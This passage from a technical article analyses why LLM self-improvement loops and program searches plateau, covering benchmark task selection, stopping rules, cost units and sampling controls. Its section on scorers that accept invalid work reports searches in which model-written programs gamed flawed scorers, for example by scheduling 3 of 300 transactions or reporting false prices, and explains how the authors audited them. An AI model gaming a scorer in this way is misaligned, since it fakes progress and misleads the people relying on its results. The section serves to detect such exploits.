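| General | 48.4 | 56.3 | 59.4 |

On the search tasks, good scaffolds added about 35 points, largely because the starting scaffold had no web-search tools. On the office tasks, the starting scaffold scored more than 60 points below the maximum of 100, but the best known scaffold gained only 5.5. A curve that flattens at 42 there is therefore close to the best known result. On the general tasks, replacing the solver with GLM-5.2 raised the starting score to 73.4, higher than any scaffold achieved with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

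A test can also run out of room for improvement when the solver is replaced with a newer model. Scaffold changes helped Claude Opus 4.8 substantially on ARC-AGI-3, but Wang and colleagues note that an existing scaffold, VISTA, reportedly scores perfectly on all 25 public games with Claude Opus 5.0. A loop that started from VISTA with the newer model could not raise that score.

### How Evo-Bench selected its tasks

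Huang and colleagues wanted tasks on which better scaffolds reliably score higher. They selected them in four steps:

1. Four models improved the same starting scaffold on 320 separate practice tasks. From the 73 versions this produced, Huang and colleagues chose 12 varied ones, three from each model.
2. They ran all 12 scaffolds on 2,329 candidate tasks from five existing benchmarks.
3. For each task, they calculated its sensitivity, which is the correlation between the 12 scaffolds' scores on that task and their average scores on all the other tasks.
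4. They removed the 397 tasks with zero or negative sensitivity, grouped the rest by difficulty, and took the most sensitive tasks from each group. Eight slightly negative tasks went back in to fill gaps.

They then divided the chosen tasks at random into 160 for the search and 448 for the final evaluation.

A correlation based on 12 scaffolds is noisy. If a task did not respond to scaffold quality, its measured sensitivity would still be positive about half the time and above 0.3 about one time in six. Picking the tasks with the highest measured sensitivity therefore selects partly for luck, just as picking the best candidate does.

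Only 17% of the candidate tasks had zero or negative sensitivity, so many of them probably respond to the scaffold. The evidence is much stronger for search than for office work, since the share was 6% on BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, and 44% on GDPval, a set of professional office tasks. Search tasks made up two thirds of the candidates, so the average used to judge a scaffold mostly reflects search performance.

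The task selection may also favour certain models. Three of the four models that wrote the 12 scaffolds were later tested on the finished benchmark, and they ranked in the top three. They may be the best at this work, but the chosen tasks also respond to the kinds of changes these models make. A task that needs an idea missing from all 12 scaffolds would tend to show low sensitivity and be excluded, so the benchmark may have too little room for new kinds of improvement.

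Huang and colleagues chose tasks for Evo-Bench that respond to scaffold changes, so gains on it are probably larger than they would be on the original benchmarks. The held-out tasks were selected the same way, so testing on them cannot detect this bias. Scoring the final scaffolds on a random sample of the original candidate tasks, excluding those used in the search, would show how large the bias is.

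### Scorers that accept invalid work

A self-optimization loop looks for whatever raises the score, including mistakes in the scorer. In Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, language models wrote and revised programs for several optimization tasks. One task was to schedule 300 transactions, in three workloads of 100, so that they finished as quickly as possible. The score was:

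score = 1,000,000/(1 + total time)

The best program that scheduled every transaction took 227 units of time and scored 4,386. Another program took 46 units and scored 21,277 because it scheduled one transaction from each workload and skipped the other 297. The scorer checked that the scheduled transactions were in a valid order, but not that every transaction was scheduled.

This exploit raises the best-so-far score almost fivefold without any real improvement, and can then hide real improvements that follow. A complete schedule would have to finish in under 46 units to set a new record, so an improvement from 227 to 200 units would not appear on the curve. *Evolution or Illusion?* lists this search method, AdaEvolve, as peaking after 40 of 200 iterations on the scheduling task, and counts the later iterations as wasted. But the exploit produced the peak score, so the flat stretch doesn't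 show how well the method could schedule all the transactions.

A second study, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), found that in the worst run the 69 best programs all used the exploit, as did more than a third of all candidates. Another method found a subtler version that skipped about 45 transactions and scored 4,973. That is only 13% above the score of the best complete schedule, so it could easily be mistaken for real progress.

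To find such programs, Oved and colleagues re-ran candidates and counted how many transactions each one scheduled. They went through each search in order and re-ran a program only if its score would beat the best valid score so far, which took about six re-runs per search instead of 200. Before the audit, AdaEvolve's best score was 5.06 times that of programs written independently, without any evolution. After the audit, it was 1.02 times.

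They checked the other four tasks as well. The last column counts the searches whose best program failed the check.

| Task | Invalid work the scorer accepted | Searches affected |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 3 of 300 transactions scheduled | 3 of 120 |
| Planning data transfers | No data sent | 2 of 113 |
| Planning data transfers | Wrong prices reported | 2 of 113 |
| Scheduling a model server | 2% of requests served | 22 of 120 |
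| Two geometry problems | None found | 0 of 240 |

The server's logs recorded how many requests each program had served, so Oved and colleagues could exclude the invalid programs without rerunning them. The scorers for the geometry problems checked the submitted answers themselves.

Rerunning a program doesn't catch every exploit. In the data-transfer task, the scorer calculated costs from prices that the program supplied, so a program with false prices got the same false score each time. Oved and colleagues found these cases by comparing the submitted network with the original one. An audit has to calculate the result from the original inputs, independently of the search's scorer.

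The best place to start looking for an exploit is the first version after a sudden jump in score, but testing the scorer with a trivial submission beforehand takes even less work. Submitting a one-transaction schedule before the search would have exposed the missing check. Once an exploit has spread, deleting it from the log corrects the reported score but not the search, because many later candidates may be revisions of the invalid program. In three of the scheduling runs, Oved and colleagues found no valid program among the top candidates and had to exclude the runs. To find out where such a run would have levelled off, a team has to fix the scorer and repeat the search.

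## Finding out whether the search simply stopped too early

Even on a sound test, a curve can go flat because good candidates are rare and the team stopped before the next one appeared. Checking for this means running the search longer, so it takes more compute than the earlier checks. How much longer the search must run depends on how long a flat stretch can last by chance.

### How long chance can keep a curve flat

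Suppose a loop draws its candidates independently from the same source and no two get the same score. After n + m candidates, the best one is equally likely to be any of them. The chance that it is among the first n, so that the last m brought no progress, is:

P(no progress) = n/(n + m)

If candidates' scores are independent draws from the same distribution, the chance that m more candidates fail to beat the best of the first n is n/(n + m). After 50 candidates, the chance of no progress is 50% for another 50, 25% for another 150 and 10% for another 450. A 95% chance of progress requires 950 more, 19 times the number already tried. The formula holds for any distribution of scores, even one with no upper limit, so a flat stretch as long as the search before it is almost no evidence of a ceiling. In the run by Lumer and colleagues, the fifth of seven scored versions was the best. Chance alone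 would leave the last two without progress 5/7, or 71%, of the time.

Many loops stop after a fixed number of failures. On open-ended tasks, *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) stopped a run after 25 rounds without improvement. If each round is one independent draw, the chance of no improvement is 1/2 in rounds 26 to 50, 2/3 in rounds 51 to 75, and 3/4 in rounds 76 to 100. These events are independent, so the chance that at least one of the three blocks brings no improvement is 1 − 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/4, or 96%. The rule would therefore stop almost every such search by round 100, however much was left to find.

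A patience limit should grow with the length of the search. *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (2026) describes a system that spends part of its budget on extra guidance when progress stalls. The system waits longer before doing this as the budget runs down, but the wait has a fixed maximum, so in a long search it would still be shorter than the formula suggests.

### Ties, noise and candidates that build on earlier ones

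Tied scores make flat stretches longer, because a candidate that only equals the best score doesn't raise the curve. If every candidate has a 50% chance of solving each of 16 tasks, 50 more candidates fail to beat the best of the first 50 about 66% of the time, compared with 50% if ties were impossible.

Noise doesn't change the formula if the loop scores each candidate once, because the formula describes scores, not true quality. But a new best score may be luck, so an extended search also needs a held-out score.

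Most loops rewrite earlier versions instead of drawing each new one independently. If the rewrites keep getting better, progress comes sooner than the formula predicts, so a long flat stretch is stronger evidence of a limit. If most rewrites of a good prompt make it worse, progress takes longer.

During a flat stretch the incumbent stays the same, so a simpler model may fit, in which each candidate has the same chance p of beating it. The chance of m failures in a row is then (1 − p)^m. At p = 4%, the lowest rate of improvement in Hu and Tang's loops, it takes 74 failures in a row to bring this chance below 5%. As a rule of thumb, m failures rule out values of p above 3/m. After 300 failures, p could still be 1%, or one improvement per 100 candidates on average. This model assumes that the proposer neither learns from its failures nor starts repeating itself.

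### Plotting progress against the logarithm of cost

If candidates are drawn independently, the average number of new best scores between candidate n and candidate 2n is about 0.7, whether n is 10 or 1,000. On a linear axis, these improvements get further apart as the search continues, so every search appears to be stalling. Plotting the search budget on a logarithmic axis gives each doubling the same width, so steady progress per doubling appears as a straight line.

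Suppose a search gains 2 points every time its cost doubles. Between candidates 200 and 400 it gains 2 points, but the last 50 candidates contribute only 0.4. The curve would seem to level off on an ordinary plot, but it would be a straight line on a plot with a logarithmic cost axis. The horizontal axis should include the cost of failed candidates, and the vertical axis should show held-out scores if the team saved its versions. A flat segment one doubling wide is the coin flip described above. The segment must span more than four doublings to bring the chance down to 5%.

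Fitting a curve to the points may not reliably show where the scores level out. The two invented curves below have the form L − A(n/10)^(−b), where n is the number of candidates and L is the limit. They pass through the same scores at 10 and 160 candidates but have different limits.

| Candidates | Score if the limit is 75 | Score if the limit is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 20 | 56.1 | 54.9 |
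| 40 | 60.8 | 59.3 |
| 80 | 64.3 | 63.3 |
| 160 | 66.9 | 66.9 |
| 1,600 | 71.8 | 76.5 |

Up to 160 candidates, the curves differ by at most 1.5 points, which is less than the standard error of a score on 500 tasks. The data therefore could not show whether the limit is 75 or 100. Even with ten times as much search, the curves would differ by only about 5 points.

Xing, He and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, fitted a similar formula to searches in which a model rewrites programs for geometry problems. It accounted for 72 to 92% of the variation in the logarithm of the remaining gap. But they measured that gap from the best published result, so they assumed the limit rather than estimating it. One of their methods later averaged 1.0003 on a circle-packing problem, above the assumed limit of 1.0. They call the fit a descriptive summary and leave open whether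 it carries over to new tasks.

### More runs or longer runs

A team can spend extra budget on depth, meaning more iterations in the same run, or on width, meaning more independent runs. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved and colleagues measured both. They tested three search strategies on five tasks, with 40 runs of 200 iterations for each combination. GPT-5 mini wrote all the programs.

They didn't need new experiments to find out what a smaller budget would have achieved. To estimate the result of k runs of t iterations, they took each run's best score after t iterations and calculated the average maximum over all possible groups of k runs. After sorting the 40 runs from worst to best, the run in position r is the best of a random group with probability:

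C(r − 1, k − 1)/C(40, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula works because, when the run ranked r is the best in a group of k, the other k − 1 runs must all come from the r − 1 runs ranked below it. For example, if four runs scored 50, 52, 55 and 60, the best of two averages 57, while a single run averages 54.25. The method is exact for the recorded runs, but at k = 40 only one group exists, so the result depends on a single best run.

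The best split between number of runs and iterations per run varied widely. With 800 candidates on the model-server task, the strategy EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations, and OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22. With the full 8,000 candidates, EvoX peaked at 60 iterations per run, and longer runs added nothing. AdaEvolve's peak at 40 iterations on transaction scheduling came from the scorer exploit described earlier.

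More runs barely helped EvoX on the server task either, raising its score from 26.254 with one run to 26.256 with 40. AdaEvolve went from 26.285 to 26.788 with the same model. That lead would mean EvoX had stopped short of what the model could do, but it may not be real, because many searches on this task ended with invalid programs.

None of the best programs for the geometry tasks were invalid, so these tasks give cleaner evidence. The goal of one is to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. The table gives the scores in hundredths.

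| Strategy | Average single run | Best of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 2.955 | 3.523 |
| OpenEvolve | 2.931 | 3.388 |
| AdaEvolve | 3.039 | 3.498 |

An average run of 200 iterations ended 13 to 16% below the best run of the same strategy, so many runs must have stopped well short of what the model and strategy could find. The ranking also changed with the number of runs. AdaEvolve led with one run and EvoX led with the best of 40, but the final gap is under 1% and depends on a single run from each strategy. The reversal was larger on the data-transfer task, where EvoX was last with one run and first with 40. However, the best program was invalid in a few searches on that task, and taking the best of 40 runs is especially likely to select such a program.

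Xing and colleagues saw the same spread when they ran one search ten times with identical settings and 512 model calls each. On circle packing, every run got close to the best known result. On the other two problems, several runs got stuck at low scores. They mention that FunSearch, an earlier program-search system, had a success rate of 4 in 140. At that rate, ten runs would have only a 25% chance of producing at least one success, and a 95% chance would take 104 runs.

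Sharing one budget among several runs can reduce this risk. On a problem about spacing points evenly, a single-run search needed 485 rounds before 90% of resampled results reached 95% of the best known score. Dividing the calls at random among ten runs cut this to 132, and favouring the more promising runs cut it to 92. Most of the reduction came from using ten runs rather than from favouring the promising ones. But too many runs can hurt, since with 50, each may get too few calls to refine anything.

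*TurboEvolve* (2026) argues for drawing more candidates at once when progress stalls and fewer when it is steady. The idea is reasonable, but the mathematical argument for it assumes that extra candidates help more during a stall, which is what it needs to prove.

### Giving the same search more time

Huang and colleagues varied the search budget on Evo-Bench with two proposers, Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2. They allowed 24 hours with 10 iterations, 36 hours with 15, and 48 hours with 20, and raised the proposer's step limit in proportion. Held-out scores rose with each extension for both models. GLM-5.2's validation measure climbed steeply up to 36 hours and then flattened, so anyone watching only that measure might have stopped before the last held-out gain.

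The validation measure is the average of the best-so-far score over all iterations. That average can't fall as a run continues, so a rise isn't evidence that the extra time helped. The held-out scores are better evidence, but each comes from a single run, and the difference between two versions' scores on 448 tasks has a standard error of roughly 2 points.

The runs also didn't always use all their time. In the main experiment, which had the 48-hour budget, Qwen3.7-Max stopped after 15 iterations and about 200 of its 1,000 steps. Most of the nine proposers stopped early because they produced invalid code or kept repeating the same ideas. Before calculating how long a flat stretch could last by chance, a team should count the candidates the loop actually tried.

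### Restarting progress by changing the search

*Harnessing Agentic Evolution* describes AEvo, a system in which a second agent reads the record of the search and edits the procedure that produces candidates. This agent can change which earlier versions the search builds on, what feedback the proposer gets, or how long the next stretch of search lasts. One test task was to reduce the number of cycles a program takes on a simulated processor. The table compares methods that used GPT-5.4 by their best result from three runs of up to 100 rounds.

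| Method | Cycles | Round of best result | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 2,464 | 100 | $0.57 |
| HyperAgents | 3,015 | 98 | $1.03 |
| Codex working alone | 1,667 | 4 | $0.96 |
| AEvo | 1,138 | 99 | $1.23 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the curves of OpenEvolve and HyperAgents as flattening once their fixed procedures stopped producing useful candidates, while AEvo's curve had flat stretches but then dropped further in steps. The same model found a program more than twice as fast as OpenEvolve's, so OpenEvolve had not reached the model's limit. Its curve had not completely flattened either, since its best result came in the last round.

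The evidence that the edits caused the later improvements is weaker, because Zhang and colleagues did not continue a copy of the stalled search with its procedure unchanged. AEvo also cost about twice as much per round as OpenEvolve. When they removed the second agent's written instructions on how to intervene, three runs reached only 2,379, 1,536 and 1,407 cycles, which suggests the quality of the interventions matters.

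The edits can also fail. In a search for agents that solve ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, progress resumed after the second agent discarded old feedback and asked for more varied candidates, but its next two revisions made the results worse. When Zhang and colleagues extended the processor run from 100 to 200 rounds, the cycle count fell from 1,138 to 1,121, a 1.5% improvement. Whether that counts as a plateau depends on the minimum improvement a team sets beforehand.

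### More candidates or more tasks per candidate

A fixed number of evaluations can test many candidates on a few tasks or a few candidates on many tasks. In the selection model from earlier, the winner's average true advantage over a typical candidate is κs²/√(s² + e²), where s is the spread in true quality, e is the measurement error and κ is the expected maximum of the normal draws. The table shows three ways to divide about 1,600 evaluations. The measurement error is 6.8 points on 16 tasks and shrinks as tasks are added.

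| Candidates × tasks | Winner's true advantage if s = 7 points | Winner's true advantage if s = 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 16 | 12.6 | 1.4 |
| 25 × 64 | 12.4 | 2.0 |
| 6 × 256 | 8.6 | 1.9 |

Trying many candidates works well when they differ a lot. Late in a search they are often nearly equal, and testing each one on more tasks works better. A loop that keeps its early settings may therefore flatten because it tests each candidate on too few tasks to detect the small improvements it finds. The calculation leaves out the resources needed to write candidates. The choice between more candidates and more tasks per candidate can also be close, since extra search made up for poorer selection in GEPA's results with small and large validation sets.

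Too large a validation set can also use up the budget before the search begins. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), GEPA scored between 59.2 and 60.1% with budgets of 100 to 300 model calls, then 64.3% with 350, so an experiment that stopped at 300 would have shown a plateau. GEPA first scores the starting prompt on 300 validation examples, and on five of the seven tasks 350 was the smallest budget tested that left calls for anything else. With 250 calls, 71% of runs returned the starting prompt unchanged, compared with 5% at 1,000 calls.

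*GEPA* (2025), which introduced the optimizer, reports that most of the optimizer's budget goes to validation, which helps to choose between candidates but gives the proposer nothing to learn from. In *Explore More, Validate Less*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) separate generating candidates from validating them. Their method adds a rewrite to the pool if it beats its parent on a small group of training questions, and any prompt in the pool can be rewritten again. The method waits until it has collected 100 prompts before scoring 20 of them on the full validation set.

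One of their two versions scored highest in seven of ten comparisons, though GEPA got 30 full validations. Taking the better of two versions favours their method somewhat. *Self-Improvement via Fast Tree-search* has a language model rank proposed code changes and runs the benchmark only on the most promising, which also saves evaluations.

### Choosing which version to build on

Most searches build on the versions with the highest scores, but a version's score is a poor predictor of how good the versions built from it will be. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) studied self-improving coding agents, which produce modified copies of themselves. For each agent, they compared the score that guided the search with the best score among its descendants (its modified copies, their copies, and so on).

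The correlation between an agent's own score and its descendants' best result was only 0.27 to 0.44, depending on the method and benchmark. Even at 0.44, the agent's score accounts for about a fifth of the variation in that result. The pooled results of the agent's descendants, excluding the branch that contained the best one, were more strongly correlated with the best result, at 0.78 on one benchmark and 0.63 on the other.

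Noise probably explains part of this difference. An agent's own score comes from a limited number of tasks, while a pooled score averages over many more attempts, and random error weakens any correlation. A loop that builds only on the top scorer would not build on a promising agent that scored low, whether the agent was unlucky or its strengths appear only in its descendants.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agents to modify by their pooled scores and decides separately whether to create a new agent or test an existing one. It creates one whenever the number of evaluations, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. This allows about 55 agents after 800 evaluations (an average of about 15 evaluations each) and about 220 agents after 8,000 (about 36 each). The search therefore shifts gradually from creating more agents to testing them more thoroughly.

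On 60 coding tasks, its best agent solved 56.7%, only two tasks more than one earlier method (53.3%) and four more than another (50.0%). *GEPA* reports a clearer difference on four tasks with Qwen3 8B. Always rewriting the best prompt raised the average score by 6.1 points, while choosing among all prompts that were best on at least one training example raised it by 12.4. A search that refined only its top prompt would have leveled off at about half the gain the other method reached.

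### A stopping rule

In *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, Yin, Liu and Qi (2026) propose a formal rule that uses results most loops already record. The incumbent's curve stays flat whenever the loop rejects a candidate, whether the candidate was nearly as good or much worse. Their rule therefore compares every candidate, including the rejected ones, with the incumbent on each task.

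The user first sets ε, the smallest average gain per candidate that is worth paying for, such as 1 point. The rule then works like PACE, ZayxShawn's acceptance test, but it bets against continued improvement. For each task, it multiplies its wealth by:

1 + λ(ε − X)

X is 1 when the candidate wins a task, −1 when it loses and 0 when it ties, and λ is the size of the bet. A new bet starts every round so that a later stall can be detected despite early gains, and the search stops when any bet's wealth reaches 20. With λ at 0.2, a candidate that loses 12 of 200 tasks, wins 6 and ties on the rest multiplies a bet's wealth by about 3.5. Three such rounds in a row bring it to 42 and stop the search.

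On SearchQA, a question-answering benchmark, the rule stopped after 4 of 40 rounds and used 91.6% fewer tokens than the full run. The version it returned scored 82.4% on 1,400 unseen questions, compared with 82.0% for the version from the full run. Based on the confidence interval, the full run could be at most 1.1 points better. With a margin of 2 points, this run meets the definition of a genuine plateau, provided that valid scores well above 82% are possible. On OfficeQA, which had only 172 test questions, the full run could have been up to 8.7 points better, so that result is largely inconclusive. In a spreadsheet experiment that was still improving at round 11, the rule correctly did not signal a stop.

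The rule tests whether the average candidate is worthwhile, which is a serious weakness for loops that keep only their best candidates. Suppose one rewrite in 20 gains 10 points and each of the others loses 1. The average rewrite loses 0.45 points, so the rule would tend to stop the search, although a loop that rejects the bad rewrites would gain 10 points every 20 rounds. Hu and Tang's rewrites were harmful on average even in loops that improved. The rule also protects only modestly against false alarms. At the setting Yin and colleagues used, it guarantees only that a search whose candidates remain worthwhile will run for an average of at least 20 rounds before the rule stops it.

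For a claim that a search has stopped paying, extending several independent runs is more convincing than extending one. A single run of 50 independent candidates would need 950 more to bring the chance of a lucky flat stretch down to 5%. If a team instead extends three runs from 50 to 150 candidates each, the chance that none of them beats its own earlier best is (1/3)³, or 3.7%. Counting the two new runs, this takes 400 more candidates instead of 950. The full procedure would be:

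1. Set the margin, such as 2 points, before seeing any new results.
2. Repeat the original search twice from the start, with the same budget.
3. Continue all three runs until each has spent three times that budget.
4. On unused tasks, score the version each run had selected at the original budget and the one it selected at the end.
5. Average the three gains and calculate a one-sided 95% upper limit, which for three runs is the mean plus 1.69 standard deviations.

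If the upper limit is below the margin, tripling the budget is not worthwhile. With gains of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 points, the mean is 0.4 and the limit is 1.1, so the search has stopped producing useful gains. With gains of 0, 0 and 3 points, the mean is 1.0 but the limit is 3.9, so the team needs more runs. All three runs share the same held-out tasks, so a claim about other tasks also needs a held-out set large enough to detect a gain of 2 points.

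This result applies to only one search procedure. Before concluding that the model is the limit, the team should use a similar budget for runs with a changed procedure, for example by building on versions that scored slightly lower, discarding old feedback, or testing each candidate on more tasks. If those runs end more than 2 points higher on the held-out tasks, the original procedure caused the plateau.

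## Comparing self-improvement with plain sampling at equal cost

Plain sampling, the simplest alternative to a self-improvement loop, means asking the same model for many independent answers and keeping the best one. A loop also keeps the best of many attempts, so part of its gain might have come without learning from earlier versions. Running plain sampling with the same budget shows how large that part is.

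The comparison also helps to explain why a loop stops improving. If sampling scores higher than the loop's plateau, the model could do better and the loop was limiting it. If sampling levels off at a lower score, the loop produced gains that repeated sampling did not. If both level off at the same score, the loop's changes had no measurable benefit, and the limit may be the model or the test.

### Control arms and repeated attempts

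A control arm gets the same budget as the self-improvement loop but keeps the scaffold fixed and spends the budget on attempting the tasks. It can use independent sampling or sequential refinement. Independent (or parallel) sampling makes k separate attempts with the starting prompt or scaffold. Sequential refinement makes attempts one after another, and the model reads a summary of the previous attempt before each new one.

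Researchers report pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt, or pass@k, the share of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k is the average over all tasks of:

1 − (1 − p)^k

In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks, an agent always solves 50, never solves 20, and has a 20% chance of solving each of the other 30 per attempt. Its pass@1 is 56%. With five attempts per task, it solves about 67% of the uncertain tasks at least once, so its pass@5 is 70%. Comparing a loop's best of five attempts with a single attempt by the starting version could therefore show a gain of 14 points even if the agent hasn't improved. Pass@5 is also useful in practice only if something, such as a software test, can identify the correct attempt.

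A control can also remove a single part of the loop. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, had a model design agents for four sets of questions and varied only which earlier designs it could see. The best agent from the starting library averaged 49.0% on test questions. When the model saw every earlier design, as in ADAS, its best agent averaged 52.2%. The average was 55.9% when it saw only the starting library and 55.2% when it saw the seven best designs so far. With three runs per setting, the differences are uncertain, but there is no sign that reading the history helped. The gain over the starting library could have come from having more designs to choose from.

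Asking a model for several different programs in one call did improve results in *TurboEvolve*. The control requested the same number in separate calls with the same context. After about 800 programs each, the average result was 0.331 with joint calls and 0.347 with separate ones, on a problem where lower is better. The number of programs was nearly equal, so the improvement did not come from extra attempts.

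### How the unit of cost changes the curve

An equal budget can mean several things, and each unit leaves something out.

| Unit | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Iterations | How many candidates each iteration produces |
| Candidates | Prompt length, retries and other model calls |
| Model calls | How long each call is |
| Tokens | Different prices for input, output and cached text, and the cost of running tests |
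| Money | Time, and later price changes |
| Wall-clock time | How many machines work in parallel |

A score curve that is straight when plotted against the number of candidates can flatten when plotted against tokens. In a hypothetical loop, the score rises by 2 points for every 100 candidates. Each prompt includes a growing history, so candidate number j uses 10,000 + 200j tokens, and each further 2-point gain takes more tokens than the last.

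| Candidates | Score | Total tokens (millions) | Points per million tokens, last 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 54 | 6 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 56 | 12 | 0.33 |
| 400 | 58 | 20 | 0.25 |

This loop makes steady progress when plotted against candidates but seems to level off when plotted against tokens. A flat stretch at the end would also look longer on the token plot, because the last 100 candidates take up 40% of the token axis but only a quarter of the candidate axis.

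If all of a method's candidates cost the same, plotting its score against cost instead of number of candidates doesn't change the shape of the curve, but the choice of unit still affects comparisons between methods. Suppose sampling gains 2 points with each doubling of attempts, and one evolved candidate costs as much as six samples. A comparison at equal numbers of candidates then gives sampling a sixth of the attempts that an equal budget would allow. Six times as many attempts is about 2.6 doublings, so the comparison understates sampling's score by about 5 points.

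Runs that use similar numbers of tokens can also differ in cost. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) ran the same scaffold search three times with GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs used similar numbers of input tokens but cost $203, $624 and $650. In the two expensive runs, the model had written scaffolds that changed earlier parts of the conversation before every call, so the provider could reuse less of its cached text. Uncached input cost more than ten times as much as cached input.

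Matching money still leaves time unequal. *TurboEvolve* reports these averages for searches on a circle-packing problem that each cost between $1.86 and $1.96:

| Method | Programs tested | Hours running the tests | Active hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| TurboEvolve | 797 | 0.63 | 1.72 |
| PartEvo | 234 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| OpenEvolve | 107 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| LoongFlow | 73 | 1.03 | 3.72 |

OpenEvolve tested the second-fewest programs but finished first. Someone with a deadline and someone with a spending limit could reasonably prefer different methods.

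Papers don't always count the same things in their budgets. The budget in *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026) includes model sessions as well as attempts at tasks, while the budgets it lists for earlier methods include only the attempts. For a scaffold loop, a fair total includes the solver's attempts, the proposer's calls, failed candidates and retries.

### Evolved programs against independent ones

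Oved and colleagues measured the effect of the budget unit in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. They added up the tokens of every model call in 600 logged runs with GPT-5 mini, covering the three strategies and five tasks described earlier. As the control, they sampled 8,000 independent programs for each task using only the task description.

Each evolved candidate used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, depending on the strategy and the task, while each independently sampled program used between 4,000 and 6,000. The ratio averaged 5.7. Evolved candidates used more tokens because their prompts contained the current program and part of the archive of earlier ones. Giving both methods the same number of model calls would not have equalized their token use, because each call in an evolutionary search used 3.3 to 4.4 times as many tokens as a sampling call.

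Oved and colleagues compared evolution with plain sampling at equal token budgets. They split evolution's budget among several runs, using whichever number worked best, since the ideal balance between the number and length of runs varies. For sampling, they generated as many programs as the same budget allowed, then calculated the expected best score for each method. With invalid programs removed, evolution's advantage was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 task-strategy pairs. In the other three, all on the problem of placing points to avoid small triangles, it was 23 to 28%.

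Switching from counting candidates to counting tokens accounts for only part of this result. At equal numbers of candidates, evolution's advantage over sampling was already 5% or less in 11 of the 15 pairs. With the switch to tokens, the average ratio of evolution's score to sampling's fell from 1.09 to 1.07. The largest correction came from checking the winning programs and removing the transaction-scheduling exploit described earlier.

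The comparison also stopped after 28 to 48 million tokens, when the sampled programs ran out. That was about a fifth of the tokens the evolutionary runs used in total, and their curves were still rising at that point. Oved and colleagues therefore describe evolution's margins over sampling as lower bounds. This is convincing for circle packing, where the last doubling of the number of samples brought no improvement, but less certain for planning data transfers, where it still added 3.6%.

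Circle packing also shows why a flat sampling curve is poor evidence of a model ceiling. Sampling had stopped improving, yet two of the evolutionary strategies scored 4% higher with the same model and the same number of tokens. That is a large difference on this problem, where *TurboEvolve* beat the published result of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-search system, by less than 0.01%.

The size of the advantage depends on both the model and the task. The table shows the score from evolution divided by the score from sampling with the same number of tokens, and the range of this ratio across the three strategies. Oved and colleagues tested the other two models on only some of the tasks.

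| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding small triangles | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 | – |
| Circle packing | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 | – |
| Planning data transfers | 0.99–1.05 | – | 1.53–1.59 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.02–1.04 | – | 1.15–1.25 |
| Scheduling a model server | 1.00 | – | 1.06–1.15 |

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution beat sampling by more than 5% in all nine pairs. Sampling nearly matched evolution with GPT-5 mini on four of the five tasks, but that result does not hold for language models in general. A team therefore has to run the sampling control with its own model and task and, if the scorer is noisy, re-score the best candidate from each method on unused tasks.

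### Scaffold evolution against extra attempts

The final product of program search is the best program found, while a scaffold loop produces a tool for solving other tasks. The plain-sampling control for a scaffold loop therefore keeps the starting scaffold and makes more attempts at each task. Wang and colleagues ran this comparison on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. They gave each method a budget of five attempts per task and averaged the results over two runs.

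They tested two kinds of scaffold change. In harness evolution, the model revises one scaffold that it uses for all tasks. In harness scaling, it revises a separate scaffold for each task after every attempt. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved by the three models.

| Method | Without tests | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
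| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

With tests available, parallel sampling scored 82.0 and harness evolution 69.7, but the first score is for the best of five attempts, as picked by the tests, while the second is the success rate of a single attempt with an evolved scaffold. Because the tests already pick its best attempt, parallel sampling has the same score in both columns. When harness evolution is also scored on its best attempt, it reaches 79.0, and the gap shrinks from 12.3 points to 3.0. Most of the remaining gap comes from GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 9.5 points lower with harness evolution, whereas GPT-5.4 scored 2.2 points higher.

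Pass@1 is better evidence about the scaffold itself, and it rose by only 2.1 points, from 67.6 to 69.7, on the same tasks that guided the changes. Wang and colleagues also report the starting scaffold's score separately for the experiments with and without tests, which happens to show how much scores vary when nothing changes. GPT-5.4 mini scored 59.4 in one and 56.9 in the other, so a gain of about 2 points could easily be noise.

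Without tests, the model had to judge its own work. Parallel sampling still gained about 4 points, while harness evolution ended slightly below the starting scaffold.

Harness evolution brought no average gain on the 34 held-out tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 was unchanged, and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. Assuming the variances from the earlier sample-size example, 34 tasks and two runs give the three-model average a standard error of roughly 3.4 points. The experiment could reliably detect only a gain of at least 9 or 10 points, so it may have missed a useful gain of 5 points.

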